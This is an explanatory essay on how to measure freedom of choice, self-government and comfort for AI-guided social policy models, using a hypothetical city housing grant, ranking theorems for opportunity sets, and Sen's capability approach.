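# Measuring freedom and comfort for AI-guided social policy

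## Welfare goals, indicators and policy models

Governments use computer models to compare social policies. An analyst describes a population in figures, applies each policy to it and sees how the figures change. The comparison can include only things expressed as numbers, as income, rent and tax already are. Most people would also want a social policy to respect or provide freedom of choice, self-government and comfort, but each of these needs a measurable stand-in, which may capture only part of what people care about. The main question about such measures is which parts of each value they must capture.

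In a hypothetical example, a city has 900 euros a month for each resident without a settled home. It can pay the money out as a cash grant or spend it on an assigned room with heating and three meals a day. With the grant, a resident can choose a neighbourhood, share with a friend, or rent somewhere cheap and eat better, but some residents will find no landlord willing to take them. The assigned room is guaranteed and warm, but the city chooses the building, the neighbours and the mealtimes.

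### The three goals

Freedom of choice concerns a person's opportunity set, the options they can choose from. Self-government can be personal or collective. Personal self-government, or autonomy, means governing one's own life by motives and values one accepts as one's own. Collective self-government is the power of a people to make, contest and change the rules they live under. A ban on overnight visitors in the city's building reduces the residents' autonomy, but an elected residents' committee with the power to lift the ban would give them some collective self-government. Comfort covers bodily ease, adequate material conditions and freedom from strain. These need separate measures because a person can have one without the others. For example, a resident may have a warm room but lie awake for fear of a neighbour.

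"Freedom" has several meanings, and the grant looks different under each. Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* distinguishes negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people, from positive freedom, being one's own master. Nobody forbids a grant-holder to rent any flat in the city, so the grant leaves negative freedom wide. A grant-holder who gambles the money away each month, and hates doing it, has that negative freedom but lacks positive freedom. A third meaning is real opportunity, which covers only the flats the resident could actually get, given the rent, the landlords and the resident's own health. A capability, something a person really could do or be whether or not they choose it, is freedom in this sense. Analysts may all report on "freedom" and still disagree about the same policy if one counts prohibitions, another interviews residents about their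 motives and a third counts obtainable flats.

### From a goal to a number

A construct is what an analyst wants to measure, such as autonomy or comfort, and an indicator is the observable quantity that stands for it. Going from a construct to an indicator, and then to a single score, takes five steps.

The first step is to define the construct. The city might decide that freedom of choice means choice of dwelling, not choice of food. Next, the analysts choose indicators: the number of vacant dwellings a resident could rent, the number of household matters out of ten (mealtimes, visitors, who shares the room and so on) that the resident decides, and the number of nights a month the bedroom stays warm. Then they collect data from rental listings, interviews and thermometers. All of these sources have gaps. For example, listings miss rooms that people let by word of mouth, and residents who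 have left the scheme are hard to interview.

Finally, the analysts combine the indicators. Dwellings and warm nights have different units, so the analysts first convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where "lowest" and "highest" are the ends of a range they have picked.

| Indicator and range | Cash grant | Assigned room |
|---|---|---|
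| Dwellings the resident could rent (0 to 20) | 12, scaled 0.60 | 1, scaled 0.05 |
| Household matters the resident decides (0 to 10) | 8, scaled 0.80 | 4, scaled 0.40 |
| Warm nights a month (0 to 30) | 21, scaled 0.70 | 30, scaled 1.00 |

An index is one number made by combining several indicators, here by a weighted average. With equal weights, the grant scores 0.70 and the room 0.48. If warm nights count for half and the other two indicators for a quarter each, the grant still leads, by 0.70 to 0.61. Suppose the analysts keep those weights but extend the range for dwellings from 20 to 100, to take the whole region as their standard. The grant's score for dwellings falls to 0.12 and the room's to 0.01, and the room then leads overall, by 0.60 to 0.58. The ranking reverses although no resident's life has changed, because the choice of range acts as a second, less visible set of weights.

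Health economists have gone furthest in trying to give such a scale meaning. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, describes the quality-adjusted life year, which places death at 0 and perfect health at 1. A gain from 0.2 to 0.4 must be worth as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8, and researchers estimate the values by asking people to choose between hypothetical states of health. To score a treatment, they predict how long patients will live, assign a level to each year and add up the levels. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses averages of these values when it recommends treatments for public funding. Manski questions some of the assumptions about people's preferences but admires the effort to measure those preferences. The city's scale counts a rise from 4 dwellings to 8 as equal to a rise from 12 to 16, but nobody has asked the residents whether they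 agree.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures its intended construct and not something else. The count of dwellings can leave out barriers to renting. If landlords turn away people who live on grants, only 2 of the 12 listed dwellings may be available to them. The count can also rise for reasons unrelated to freedom. When a district's employers close, people leave and vacancies rise, so the count would show more freedom there. Satisfaction surveys have a similar weakness as indicators of comfort, since someone who has slept outdoors for years may give any room the highest rating.

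One way to test an indicator is to see how it responds to a change whose effect is already known. If the city lifts its ban on visitors, the number of household matters that residents decide should rise and the number of warm nights should stay the same. Another way is to compare several indicators of the same construct. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, gives an example from the British probation service, which supervises people after prison. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and tied part of the arrangement to results. The share of offenders who reoffended then fell slightly, while the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%. The share alone would have suggested a small success, but Gilbert judges that the rise in frequency far outweighed it.

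### Describing, predicting and optimising

How good an indicator has to be depends on its use. An indicator can be used to describe how things stand, as a national reoffending rate is, or to predict something not yet known. It becomes a target when someone optimises it, meaning that people or machines choose their actions to raise it.

The probation contracts show how a figure can be useful for description but unsuitable as a target. Gilbert notes that reoffending data take two years to arrive and do not show which provider was responsible. These limits matter little in a historical table, but in the contracts they meant that the ministry was paying for results it could not adequately measure and had no early warning of problems. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million.

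*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) compares the formulas for prediction and optimisation in machine learning. Let X be what the city knows about a resident and Y the comfort the resident would reach in an assigned room. A prediction method chooses a function g to minimise the average error, for instance the average of (g(X) − Y)². An assignment method chooses a rule h to maximise the average of h(X) · (Y − c), where h(X) is 1 if the city assigns the room and 0 if it does not, and c is the level of comfort at which the room is worth its cost. Since nobody knows Y in advance, the best available rule is to assign a room whenever the predicted comfort g(X) is at least c.

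The assignment rule uses predictions to decide where people live, so a bad prediction affects someone's housing. The rule has no term for whether residents want to live in the rooms they are assigned, so their wishes affect the result only if the designers include them in Y. The data are also limited, a problem Kasy illustrates with banks that learn about repayment only from the people they lend to. The city would likewise learn how people fare in assigned rooms only from those it had placed in them.

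### The parts of an AI-guided policy model

An AI-guided policy model uses machine learning or learning agents to simulate, rank or propose policies. A complete model has a simulated population, a set of policies, an objective function and a search or learning procedure. Many working systems have only some of these.

The simulated population is usually a list of households. PolicyEngine UK, an open-source model of British taxes and benefits, uses machine learning to help build this list. According to HM Treasury's *HMT: Policy Engine UK* (2024), the procedure starts by pooling several years of a household survey. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, are trained on tax records and fill in incomes that the survey misses. The program then gradually adjusts how many real households each survey household represents until the totals come close to official statistics.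 When the Treasury compared the results with its existing model, almost 60% of the national insurance figures agreed to within 0.5%; income tax figures agreed less closely. The Treasury had not deployed PolicyEngine when it published this record in December 2024. The Nuffield Foundation's page on a project it funds, *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation*, describes the tools as in use within government.

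PolicyEngine's data cover income, wealth, spending, tax and some personal details such as age and education. A model with those data could calculate the exact cost of the grant and the room, but it would have no variable for the visitors' rule. Some researchers have begun to add other kinds of variables. *The Public Policy Preference Calculator (TriplePC)* (2025) extends a British welfare model from household finances to health effects and the public's preferences between policies.

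Simulated households can also react to policy changes. In *Could AI help assess housing need and deliver more social homes?*, Lee interviews Omar Guerrero of the Alan Turing Institute, who builds models in which each household has its own income, assets and budget and adjusts its behaviour. Such a model could be used to simulate what happens if landlords pay council tax instead of tenants. For the invented city, the main thing to track would be rents, which may rise once a thousand people arrive with 900 euros each.

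The set of policies contains the alternatives to be compared, such as a grant of 700, 900 or 1,100 euros, a room with or without meals, or perhaps a choice between grant and room. If nobody includes that last option, the model cannot select it. The objective function is the formula whose value the model is designed to maximise, and it could be the city's index. The choice of this function is a weak point in ordinary policy economics too. Manski observes that economists have mostly had to assume a welfare function because society has not provided one, and that some choose a function to justify a conclusion they already favour.

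The search procedure can be as simple as trying every policy. For cases with too many policies to try, RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly moves from the current policy to a slightly better one, while a language model simulates the stakeholders who review each version. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that brought more reward.

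So far, governments mostly use AI in policy work for more modest tasks. In the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 13 of 36 member countries reported using AI to support policymaking in 2023 and 2024, compared with 11 of 33 in the previous round. A more recent example is Policy Atlas, a tool from the British innovation charity Nesta that finds and summarises research evidence. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that officials tried the tool on live policy questions from late 2025 into 2026, including 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. The tool helps officials find options and has no objective function to maximise.

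The United Arab Emirates has announced a plan much closer to a complete model. The UAE Government (2026) plans a "digital twin" of its whole body of law, which would simulate the effects of laws on the economy and society and propose amendments, with humans deciding at every critical point. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, a law firm's account of the plan, adds that the system would monitor new laws against defined metrics. These metrics would serve the same purpose as the city's index. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a newspaper report named after the minister in charge, described the system in November as still under development.

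### Letting people vote on the objective

One response to the influence of the objective function is to let the people affected choose it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made this idea central to Social Environment Design, the framework they proposed in *Position*. Earlier work on simulated taxation had fixed the planner's goal in advance, whereas each round of this framework opens with a vote. Human or AI participants report their preferences, and a voting rule converts the reports into an objective. A planner then sets the rules of a simulated economy to maximise that objective, within a limit on how far the new rules may depart from the old. The participants respond, each pursuing their own reward and seeing only part of what is happening. The next round begins with a new vote and the economy as the last round left it.

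The sample objectives all begin from uᵢ, the total reward that participant i can expect over time, with later rewards counting for less. The utilitarian objective is the sum of all the uᵢ, and the egalitarian objective is the lowest uᵢ. Nash welfare is the n-th root of the product of all the uᵢ, where n is the number of participants. Suppose the grant gives two residents 9 and 4, and the room gives each of them 6. The grant has the higher utilitarian sum (13 against 12), the room has the higher minimum (6 against 4), and both have a Nash welfare of 6. A vote between these formulas can therefore settle the policy even when everyone agrees on the facts.

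Zhang and colleagues illustrated the framework with a game in which players pick apples, which never grow back in an area that has been stripped bare. The planner taxes the harvest in three brackets and shares the revenue equally. Its objective is η times the total harvest plus (1 − η) times the harvest of the poorest player, where η is the players' average selfishness on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers assumed that selfish players want output and unselfish ones want equality, rather than having the players vote. They published the code as a research agenda, without experimental results, and left open how to protect minority views and how to handle participants who misreport their preferences. The voting rule can also include the planner's own preferences, so the participants may not be the only ones who decide.

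Another difficulty in measuring freedom is that the rewards may not reflect whether a resident had a choice. Suppose a city assigns a resident the room they would have chosen from any list of dwellings. They would have the same bed and meals if the city had offered them the list instead. Unless the simulation includes a reward for choosing, uᵢ is the same in both cases, and so is the value of every sample objective. Zhang and colleagues allow custom welfare functions, so a designer could add a term for the other dwellings the resident was free to take, but would first need a way to count them.

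## Freedom of choice as the number and variety of options

The simplest way to measure how much freedom a resident had in choosing a dwelling is to count the dwellings they could have taken. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) stated three plausible axioms for ranking opportunity sets by the freedom they offer, and proved that only ranking them by the number of options satisfies all three. They called this a "naive principle" and took the result as a sign that at least one axiom had to be rejected. Economists and philosophers have disagreed ever since about which one.

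### Why three axioms lead to counting

Write A ≽ B for "set A offers at least as much freedom as set B", A ≻ B for "A offers more" and A ~ B for "they offer the same". The ranking has to be transitive, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The three axioms are:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for all options x and y. Two people with one option each are equally free, whatever the options are.
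- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options x and y. Two options give more freedom than one.
- Independence: if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or taking it away again, does not change how they compare.

The theorem is that A ≽ B if and only if A has at least as many options as B. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) gives a short proof, which relies on the fact that sets of equal size must tie. For {a, b} and {c, d}, the no-choice axiom gives {a} ~ {c}, and adding b to both sides gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. The axiom also gives {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both sides gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}. The same method works for larger sets, replacing one option at a time.

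The proof must also show that an extra option always raises freedom. Strict monotonicity gives {x, y} ≻ {x}. Adding z to both sides gives {x, y, z} ≻ {x, z}, and further additions extend this to sets of any size. If A has more options than B, removing options from A until it is as large as B leaves a set C. Then A ≻ C and C ~ B, so A ≻ B. The proof thus shows that every pair of sets is comparable, which the axioms do not assume.

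### Testing the axioms

Indifference between no-choice situations seems right if freedom of choice means having alternatives, since a person with only one option has no alternatives. It seems less convincing when one resident's only option is a sound flat and another's is a flooded cellar. Part of the disagreement may be about words. Carter, in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, objects that economists often use "freedom" as shorthand for "freedom of choice", although a person can gain one without the other. For example, someone in a room with a single unlocked door is free to leave but has no choice of doors.

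Members of the public are divided too. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare two patients whose insurance plans covered different hospitals. Each hospital had one percentage score for its staff and another for its comfort. In one comparison, each plan covered a single hospital, and one hospital scored 80% on both measures while the other scored 60%. Of the respondents, 55% judged the patients equally free, but 42% thought the patient with the better hospital had more freedom of choice.

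Strict monotonicity is harder to defend when the added option is useless. The economist Amartya Sen thinks a person who can already have a car could reasonably deny that the option of a similar car with a defective gearbox adds to their opportunities. In the hospital survey, one patient could choose between two hospitals that scored about 70 for staff and 90 for comfort. The other could also choose a third, which scored 20 for staff and 30 for comfort. Of the participants, 55% judged the patient with three options freer, 30% saw no difference and 15% judged that patient less free.

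Foster shows that weakening strict monotonicity to {x, y} ≽ {x}, so that a second option may add nothing, changes very little. Only two rankings then satisfy the axioms, the count and a trivial ranking on which all sets tie. If independence also covers only the addition of options and not their removal, the axioms allow a family of capped counts, which score a set by its number of options up to some limit k. With k = 5, a resident with 12 available dwellings is as free as one with 40 and freer than one with 3. A capped count seems more sensible than a plain count, but it still depends only on the number of options. Foster concludes that the result comes mainly from the no-choice axiom, because treating all single options alike leaves only their number as a basis for comparing sets.

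*Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) gives a counterexample to independence. Suppose a traveller who can go only by train is as free as one who can go only in a blue car, so that {train} ~ {blue car}. If both can also use a red car, independence implies that {train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}. Yet the first traveller can choose between rail and road, and the second only between two colours of car. Foster's weaker version of independence has the same problem, because the example only adds an option and never removes one. Anyone who accepts the tie between the single options has to give up the idea that a new option adds the same amount of freedom to every set. Giving it up seems right, since a red car is worth less to someone who already has a blue one.

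### Counting kinds of option

One repair is to count kinds of option. Pattanaik and Xu, who proved the counting theorem, proposed a way to do this in "On Diversity and Freedom of Choice" (2000). Their method sorts a set into the smallest possible number of groups of similar options and counts the groups. The train and the red car then make two groups, and the two cars make one.

A drawback of this method is that somebody has to decide beforehand which options count as similar. Two flats on the same staircase are much alike for most tenants, but not for a wheelchair user if only one of them is on the ground floor. A yes-or-no judgement of similarity is also crude, because it can't reflect that a bicycle differs from a car, but less than walking does.

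Bervoets and Gravel require a little more information, a ranking of pairs of options from most to least dissimilar. Their rule compares two sets by the most dissimilar pair in each. In their example, going on foot and taking the train are the most dissimilar of four ways to travel. The set {foot, train} therefore beats {bike, car, train}, which is plausible. But it also ties with the set of all four, which Bervoets and Gravel find counterintuitive. Comparing the next most dissimilar pairs would break that tie, but a large and varied set would still lose to a set of two options whenever those two were more dissimilar than any pair in the large set. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, had earlier proposed ranking sets by the range of their options and looked for ways to settle conflicts between range and number.

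Adding up the dissimilarities between all pairs would let the other options count, but it requires a numerical distance for each pair. Bervoets and Gravel doubt that such numbers exist even in biology, where researchers have worked hardest on diversity. Most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but few would say it differs exactly twice as much.

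### Bringing in preferences

Another group of repairs uses people's preferences. The table compares three lists of dwellings for one resident. The resident likes the cheapest studio best, and it costs the same on every list.

| Measure | Three studios, alike except in rent | A studio and a room in a shared house | A studio and a dearer, damp basement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 3 | 2 | 2 |
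| Number of kinds | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Best option for this resident | Cheapest studio | Cheapest studio | Cheapest studio |
| Options a reasonable person might choose | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Economists usually value a set by its best option. On this rule, A ≽ B if the person likes something in A at least as much as everything in B. The rule deals easily with the defective gearbox and the flooded cellar, but it gives no value to unchosen options, so the three lists tie. Foster illustrates the problem with Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. The rule gives the same score to a society that offers Jill only engineering and one that offers her a wide range of careers, including engineering.

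A measure that combines the value of the best option with the number of options can reverse its ranking of two sets when the same option is added to both. Foster scores the best option by how many of all conceivable options it beats or equals, and averages this score with the number of options in the set. Suppose set A has 3 options and its best scores 7, while set B has 4 options and its best scores 5. A leads by 5 to 4.5. Adding a new option that scores 8 to both sets puts B ahead by 6.5 to 6.

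In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) propose an adjustable way to combine freedom of choice with the value of the options. They discard any option if another is better on at least one dimension of welfare and no worse on the rest. They then value the remaining options and apply a function φ to those values. If φ is convex, meaning that it rises ever more steeply, the best options dominate the result. Lower-valued options count for relatively more if φ is concave. This makes the compromise explicit, but the analyst still has to choose φ.

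Nicolas Gravel's *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* identifies a more general difficulty with Sen's suggestion that preferences should supplement freedom in the ranking of sets. To illustrate, suppose a resident likes flats X and Z equally and likes Y less. One set ranks above another if it contains everything in the other and something more. If neither set contains the other, they are ranked by their best flats. Then {X} ties with {Z}, and {Z} ties with {X, Y}, because their best flats are equally good. Transitivity requires {X} and {X, Y} to tie as well, but {X, Y} ranks higher because it contains X and also Y.

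Gravel proved that a ranking which supplements freedom in this way is transitive only if the person's own preferences already favour the sets with more freedom. Freedom then has only instrumental value, as a means to what the person wants. Without that assumption, the strict comparisons can still be consistent with one another, but the ties make the ranking intransitive. An analyst could avoid the clash in the example by ranking sets by their best option and breaking ties by the number of options, but that brings back the plain count, which ignores whether options are duplicates.

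### What a reasonable person might want

Options that a person doesn't choose are easier to value when nobody is sure what the person will want. Foster's "effective freedom" ranking starts from a list of preferences that the person might turn out to have. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if, under every preference on the list, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. In Foster's example, Kamala wants films with dancing and no fights on some nights, and films with fights and no dancing on others. She has more freedom choosing between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting than between two films with moderate amounts of each, because the first pair includes a better film for either kind of night. Many other pairs of sets can't be ranked, because each set is better than the other under some preference on the list. If the list includes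 every conceivable preference, A ranks at least as high as B only when A contains everything in B.

A count removes these gaps. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu, who proved the counting theorem, proposed counting the options in a set that at least one reasonable person would like best. This measure, in the last row of the table, seems to give the most sensible answers there. The extra studios and the damp basement add nothing, and the shared house does. But Bervoets and Gravel point out that a new option can lower the score. Suppose a large, cheap flat joins the list with the studio and the shared house, and every reasonable person would like it best. The score falls from 2 to 1, although the resident has lost none of the earlier options.

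Preference-based measures of freedom must also specify whose preferences to use. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella explains that a person's actual preferences may be adaptive, meaning that they have adjusted to a restricted life. Someone who has stopped wanting what they cannot have would then appear to lack nothing. Using reasonable preferences instead avoids this problem, but they are hard to define and hard to identify. Costella thinks both difficulties can be avoided while still using the person's own considered preferences. If housing officials draw up a list of reasonable wishes and leave out the wish to live with a dog, homes that accept dogs will add nothing to anyone's measured freedom.

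Puppe and Xu try to assume less in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*. They call an option essential to a set if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. To compare two sets, they pool them, find the options essential to the pool and ask which set contains more of them. If every option is always essential, this gives the same ranking as counting all the options in each set.

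The rule can rank sets of options in a circle. Suppose an excellent flat makes three ordinary flats pointless for anyone who can have it, but does not affect two houseboats. The three ordinary flats beat the two houseboats by 3 to 2, and the houseboats beat the excellent flat by 2 to 1. But the excellent flat beats the three ordinary flats by 1 to 0, because none of the three is essential once the excellent flat is in the pool. Puppe and Xu show that their rule is transitive only under very restrictive conditions, which they say gives their results an "impossibility flavor". They conclude that a ranking of freedom needs more information than which options are essential. The rule also requires some knowledge of when a person loses freedom, which is much of what a measure of freedom should provide.

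### Whether freedom has a value of its own

These repairs reflect a dispute about why options matter. The political philosopher Ian Carter argued in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that freedom has value apart from the value of the particular things a person is free to do. Money is valuable in a similar way, since people want more of it before they know what they will buy. If Carter is right, it makes sense to ask how much freedom someone has overall, and a measure should not exclude options merely because an observer thinks poorly of them.

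Critics reply that particular freedoms matter, not their total. The philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Londoners had to stop at red lights many times a day, so a tally of restricted acts might make Albania the freer country. A defender of counting can answer that a ban on religion prevents far more acts than a red light, which only delays a journey. That may well be true, but most people don't need to count acts to be sure that Albania was less free.

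Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, attacks the idea that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. In the main example a person may be able to buy insurance, go without it or get it free. Reasonable people can disagree about whether to buy or go without, but all of them would rather have it free. Gustafsson argues that anyone who values choice for its own sake should accept these comparisons of the value of the choice on offer:

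- {buy, go without} is better than {buy}, because reasonable people differ over the two options.
- {free, buy, go without} is no better than {free}, because nobody could sensibly want the additions.
- {free, buy, go without} is at least as good as {buy, go without}, because extra options do no harm.
- {free} is no better than {buy}, because neither offers any choice.

These claims cannot all be true. Since extra options do no harm, {free} and the full set are equally good. The full set is at least as good as {buy, go without}, which is better than {buy}. So {free} is better than {buy}, which contradicts the last comparison. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value, but accepts that it is often useful.

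The weakest of these premises is probably that an option adds nothing if no sensible person would want it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka rejects it because someone who picks one option out of ten also turns down the other nine and is responsible for each refusal. Gustafsson answers with the example of an employee whose boss offers, without any pressure, to cut their salary to any lower figure they like. The employee now has many more options, but it is hard to see what is good about having them. This reply is strong for pay cuts but weaker for options that only look foolish to an outsider.

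The public leans towards Hurka's view, at least when extra choice involves no trade-off. Ferreira and colleagues found that when participants judged one plan freer although its best hospital was no better than the other plan's, they also judged the freer plan better overall in 48% of cases. About 85% of participants did so at least once. Some of these answers concerned hospitals that no patient would sensibly pick, so a wish to keep useful options open cannot explain them all. Survey answers cannot show that freedom has intrinsic value, but they show that a model which scores only the best option leaves out something many people care about.

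Gerald Dworkin raised a different doubt in a 1982 essay, *Is More Choice Better than Less?* He thought more choice is often better, but not always. Choosing takes time and information. A person who can choose is also responsible for the result, and may be pressured to choose in a particular way. If the city lets residents pick between the grant and the room, officials may have less sympathy for a resident who takes the grant and then loses the flat. For Dworkin, the thing valuable in itself is being recognized as capable of making choices, which does not require ever more options.

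Ferreira and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments that support part of this. In one, more than a quarter of participants preferred to have tempting options taken away. In the other, participants valued a menu less than their favourite item on it, perhaps because they feared choosing badly.

These drawbacks are a good reason to measure freedom and well-being separately. If an analyst subtracts the strain of choosing from the freedom score, a low score could mean either that people have few options or that choosing among them is tiring. Participants in the hospital survey mostly distinguished freedom from well-being. When they judged freedom, 68% answered in line with rules based mainly on the number of hospitals. When they judged which plan was better overall, only 16% did, while 37% answered in line with rules based on the best hospital.

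### What a statistical office could count

A statistical office can count options of one type, such as dwellings, hospitals, schools or jobs, even though it cannot list everything a person might do. Fayard and colleagues mention a convenient way to limit the count, which is to include only what someone can reach within a given travel budget. For housing, the office could count the vacant dwellings that are within 45 minutes of a resident's work, that the resident can afford, and whose landlords would accept the resident as a tenant.

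The office would have to decide in advance what counts as one option. Gustafsson notes that the same situation can be described as a choice between getting insurance and going without, or between buying it, getting it free and going without. The count rises from two to three without any change in the person's life. The office therefore needs one published classification for all districts and years, or a new way of listing flats will look like a gain in freedom.

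The office could then report the number of available dwellings, the number of kinds, and the number of kinds left after it removes dwellings that are worse than another in some recorded respect and better in none. For the last figure, people need to agree only that lower rent and more space are improvements, without weighing rent against size. This step can remove a dwelling by mistake when the records omit something important, such as that the tenant's sister lives next door.

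Suppose the 12 dwellings open to a grant-holder in the invented city are eight similar studios in one tower, two rooms in shared houses, a flat at the end of a bus line and a damp basement near the centre. The basement is smaller and more expensive than the studios and no better in any other way. The three figures are then 12 for dwellings, 4 for kinds of dwelling, and 3 for kinds once the basement is excluded as worse than the studios. The assigned room scores 1 on each. If the city demolishes the tower, the number of dwellings falls from 12 to 4 and the number of kinds from 4 to 3. The third figure stays at 3 because the basement now counts, since no remaining dwelling is better in every respect. An office that published only this third, most refined figure would report that the demolition had not reduced the residents' freedom.

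## What a person can really do

A statistical office can record where a resident lives, but it usually can't count the resident's options because it has no record of the other homes the resident could have taken. This problem applies to Amartya Sen's capability approach in every area of life, because its assessment of how people are doing is based partly on the options they had but did not take.

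### From resources to functionings

Sen's account starts with resources, such as money or a bicycle. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as travelling or being well nourished. Robeyns (2017) explains in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* that people value a bicycle mainly because it takes them places faster than walking. How much a bicycle helps someone travel depends on conversion factors, the conditions that determine what a person can do with a resource. These can be personal (whether the owner can ride), social (whether local custom lets women cycle) or environmental (whether the roads are passable).

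In simplified notation, let X be the set of resource bundles a person could obtain, and let f(x) be the life that the person's conversion factors allow them to lead with bundle x. The capability set C = {f(x) : x ∈ X} contains all the lives open to that person. The person chooses one life from C, and that life consists of their functionings. Two residents with the same 900 euros have the same X, but their capability sets differ if one uses a wheelchair and most of the city's cheap flats are up a staircase.

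Income can be a poor guide to what people achieve. Robeyns cites Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi's 1997 study of Chilean households, in which income by itself did not significantly explain shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition. What people can do with their income also depends on how others live. Adam Smith noticed in the eighteenth century that appearing in public without shame takes better clothes in some societies than in others.

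Robeyns defines functionings neutrally, so they include bad ones, such as suffering from a painful illness. The value of others depends on the circumstances. For example, some people care for a sick relative because they want to, and others because nobody else will. Robeyns suggests that it is valuable to be able to give care while having a real option not to, one that wouldn't leave the relative neglected. Large surveys rarely contain enough information to tell whether a carer has that option.

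### Fasting and starving

A fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little and be equally thin, but only the fasting person's capability set includes being well nourished, because they could eat. Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, traces this contrast to Sen's criticism of economists who judge a situation only by its outcome. Sen's 1987 lecture *Freedom of Choice* questions the usual economic practice of valuing a set by its best option, a rule that implies that locking the fasting person's larder would do no harm.

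A list of prohibitions would not distinguish between the two people either. Sen notes that many modern famines happened when food was fairly plentiful. Landless labourers, herders and fishermen starved because they could no longer afford food, although nobody had forbidden them to buy it.

Capability is hard to measure because data record only the life a person chose, while the capability is the whole set of lives they could have chosen. A recorded choice shows only that this option was in the set. If there are three possible ways to live, someone living in one of them might have had only that option, that option and either of the others, or all three, which makes four possible sets. With n ways to live, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹. *Measuring Housing Inequality with the Value of Freedom in the Capability Approach* (Kimhur, 2024) gives the example of two women in equally pleasant living rooms. One can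 go out whenever she likes and the other stays in because her partner oppresses her, but they would get the same score in a survey of housing conditions.

### Asking people, or assuming what they would choose

The most direct solution is to ask people what they could do. Andreassen and Di Tommaso (2018), in *Estimating capabilities with random scale models. Women's freedom of movement*, describe surveys by the economist Paul Anand and others that asked about opportunities to attend social events and the ability to walk safely at night. In one of these surveys, Italians reported more opportunities for social events than Britons or Americans, but less ability to walk safely. Such questions need few assumptions, but people who have adjusted to a restricted life may not report the restrictions. Others may not know the answer. For example, a resident who has never tried to rent a flat can't say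 which landlords would refuse.

Another solution is to infer a capability from a basic functioning. If almost everyone who could be well nourished would choose to be, malnutrition is good evidence that a person lacks the capability. Silva-Leander notes that two of the best-known measures inspired by Sen, the Human Development Index and the Multidimensional Poverty Index, record achieved functionings.

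This works reasonably well for hunger, since few people fast for long, but badly for activities on which tastes differ. Someone who never goes to concerts may dislike music or be unable to afford a ticket. The method also reveals little about people who do have the functioning. A resident of the city's assigned room is warm and well fed, as are many prisoners, but this shows only that they could be warm and well fed, not that they could have lived elsewhere.

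### Women's freedom of movement in Italy

Andreassen and Di Tommaso used a statistical model to infer women's capability sets from what the women did. Their data came from a telephone survey on violence against women that Italy's statistical institute conducted in 2006. They selected 17,350 women aged 26 to 65 who had a partner, leaving out the few who were unable to work. For each woman they counted up to eight activities:

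- meeting friends
- going out in the evening
- shopping
- driving
- sport
- going to the cinema, theatre or concerts
- volunteering or belonging to a club or party
- other outings, such as museum visits

About 26% of the women did at most two of these, 20% did three and 54% did four or more. Andreassen and Di Tommaso assumed that each woman had one of three capability sets. She could do at most two activities, at most three, or as many as she liked. The probability of observing a woman at activity level j is then

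Pr(j) = Σ r(C) · P(j | C),

where the sum runs over the three sets. Here r(C) is the probability that she has set C, and P(j | C) is the probability that she would choose level j from it. The choice probability has the form P(j | C) = exp(vⱼ) / Σ exp(vₖ), where the sum covers the levels in C and vₖ is the predictable part of the appeal of level k to a woman of her age and education. A random term for unrecorded tastes produces this formula.

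Only women with the full set can do four or more activities, so at that level the sum has a single term. Suppose, as an invented example, that 45% of a group do four or more, and 60% would if they were free to. The share with the full set is then 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so a quarter of the group is restricted. If only 50% would do four or more when free to, the share is 0.90 and a tenth is restricted. The survey measures the share who do four or more, but the share who would if they were free to has to come from the model.

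To estimate it, Andreassen and Di Tommaso assumed that certain facts about a woman affect only her preferences and others only her restrictions. In their preferred version, her age and education affect her preferences. Her health, work and region affect her restrictions, as do her partner's education, the age gap between them and any violence by the partner. They then tried a version in which health and work affect preferences instead.

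| Estimated share of all women | Health and work affect restrictions | Health and work affect preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do at most two activities | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Able to do at most three | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| Restricted in total | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Would move up to four or more if nobody were restricted | 16.6% | 15.4% |

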